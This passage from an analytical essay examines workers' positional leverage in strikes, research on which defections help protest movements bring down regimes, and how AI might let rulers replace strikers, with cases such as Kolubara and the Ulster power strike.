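John Womack, a historian of Mexico, argues that workers' leverage comes mainly from their position in a chain of production, and that their skill is secondary. According to *In Search of Worker Strategy* (Moody, 2023), Womack looks for the places where one stage of production connects to the next, such as a port or a loading dock, where the workers may be quite unskilled. Womack's own example is the cleaners and maintenance staff of a tall office building, which soon becomes unusable without them.

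Workers' position mainly determines reserve time, as centrality does in Hickson's account of firms, while their skill mainly affects replacement time. An employer who has to obey labour law may be unable to replace cleaners during a strike, but a regime could send in soldiers to clean the same day. The Ulster power workers had the advantages of both position and skill.

The Italian sociologist Luca Perrone tried to measure workers' positional power by using input-output tables, the kind of data behind Binder's model, to estimate how much a strike in one industry would disrupt the others. This work includes *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike* (Perrone, 1983). Moody reports that workers in industries where a strike would be more disruptive seemed to gain somewhat higher wages, but were hardly more likely to strike. Perhaps the threat of a strike was enough to get them a raise. A conference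 paper from August 2026, *Structural Leverage at Work*, extends the method from industries to occupations by adding data on who works in which industry. That would be more useful for judging which workers a regime depends on, although input-output tables show normal trade between industries, not what a ruler could survive without.

Katy Fox-Hodess, who has studied dockworkers in Latin America, points out that the state is more likely to intervene in a strike the more strategic the industry is. She also finds that dockers can seldom use their strategic position where unions in general are weak. Moody notes that in the United States, President Bush used a court order against dockers in 2002 and President Biden's administration prevented a rail strike in 2022. Strategically placed workers can also lose their colleagues' support. After car workers won union recognition at General Motors in 1937,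 small groups in key departments often stopped work for their own benefit, which could leave people in other departments without work or pay.

Researchers disagree about how AI affects workers' leverage. Nantina Vgontzas argues that the AI systems directing work in Amazon's warehouses have largely removed it. Moody replies that people still had to load, pick, pack and deal with faults wherever goods passed from one machine to another, so they could still hold up the flow. Both could be right about a regime, because workers at those points might be able to stop a warehouse for a day but be replaced by the end of the week.

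### Which defections bring regimes down

Political scientists have compared hundreds of protest movements to find out whose support matters most. *The Pillars of Protest*, a review of this research by Dahl, Gjerløw and Rudolfsen, concludes that the security forces matter most. It cites a finding by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan that nonviolent campaigns are 46 times as likely to succeed if large parts of the security forces change sides.

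This figure makes sense only as a ratio of odds. If a campaign had a 20 per cent chance of success without defections, the odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 46 gives 11.5 to 1, or a 92 per cent chance. Some of this association probably arises because soldiers are more likely to desert a ruler who is already losing. The security forces are not always decisive. In South Africa, business leaders who were losing money to boycotts helped push the government into negotiations to end apartheid.

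*We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig, 2019) examined mass movements against governments from 1900 to 2006 and found that those dominated by industrial workers were the most likely to lead to democracy. Their research article, *Who Revolts?* (2019), found that this result held up under a range of tests, while the evidence for middle-class movements was mixed. *Striking it Free?* (2017) found that campaigns with national trade unions were more likely to succeed in the short term and less likely to fail. Larger campaigns were also more likely to succeed but not reliably less likely to fail, which suggests that unions contribute something besides numbers, such as organisation and workers whom the state needs.

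None of these studies separates industrial workers by trade, so they cannot show whether a thousand grid operators would help a movement more than a thousand car workers. Many also measure whether a country became a democracy, but a ruler can fall without that happening.

The underlying data have a more basic weakness, because historians are likely to record a peaceful campaign that topples a government but may overlook one that fades away. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak 2023) tested how much this could affect Chenoweth and Stephan's best-known claim, that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. On average, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign to the main sample was enough to overturn the statistical result. The study did not retest the effect of defections, which was a finding of the same research. The six cases in this section have a similar bias,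 because people remember the strikes at Kolubara in 2000 much better than the five in 1993.

Peaceful movements have also become less successful. Dahl and other co-authors found that such movements clearly increased the chance of democracy only between about 1980 and 2010. Their possible reasons for the recent decline include smaller crowds, less varied tactics, more violence by protesters, and new technology that lets governments pick out leading opponents without provoking a wider revolt. If technology is part of the cause, AI surveillance would make the decline worse.

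### What AI might have changed

No ruler in these cases could use AI to replace strikers or guide substitutes. AI would probably have helped most in Northern Ireland, where soldiers were available and some technical staff were still working. With expert guidance from AI through a headset, they might have kept the Ballylumford power station running for more than another day. They would still have needed time to practise, and a mistake could have caused a wider blackout.

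At Kolubara, the police could have used AI to learn how the machines worked, but digging 70,000 tonnes of coal a day took thousands of people. There were only 800 officers, and a hostile crowd surrounded them. Milošević would have needed many more replacement workers and enough loyal police to protect them.
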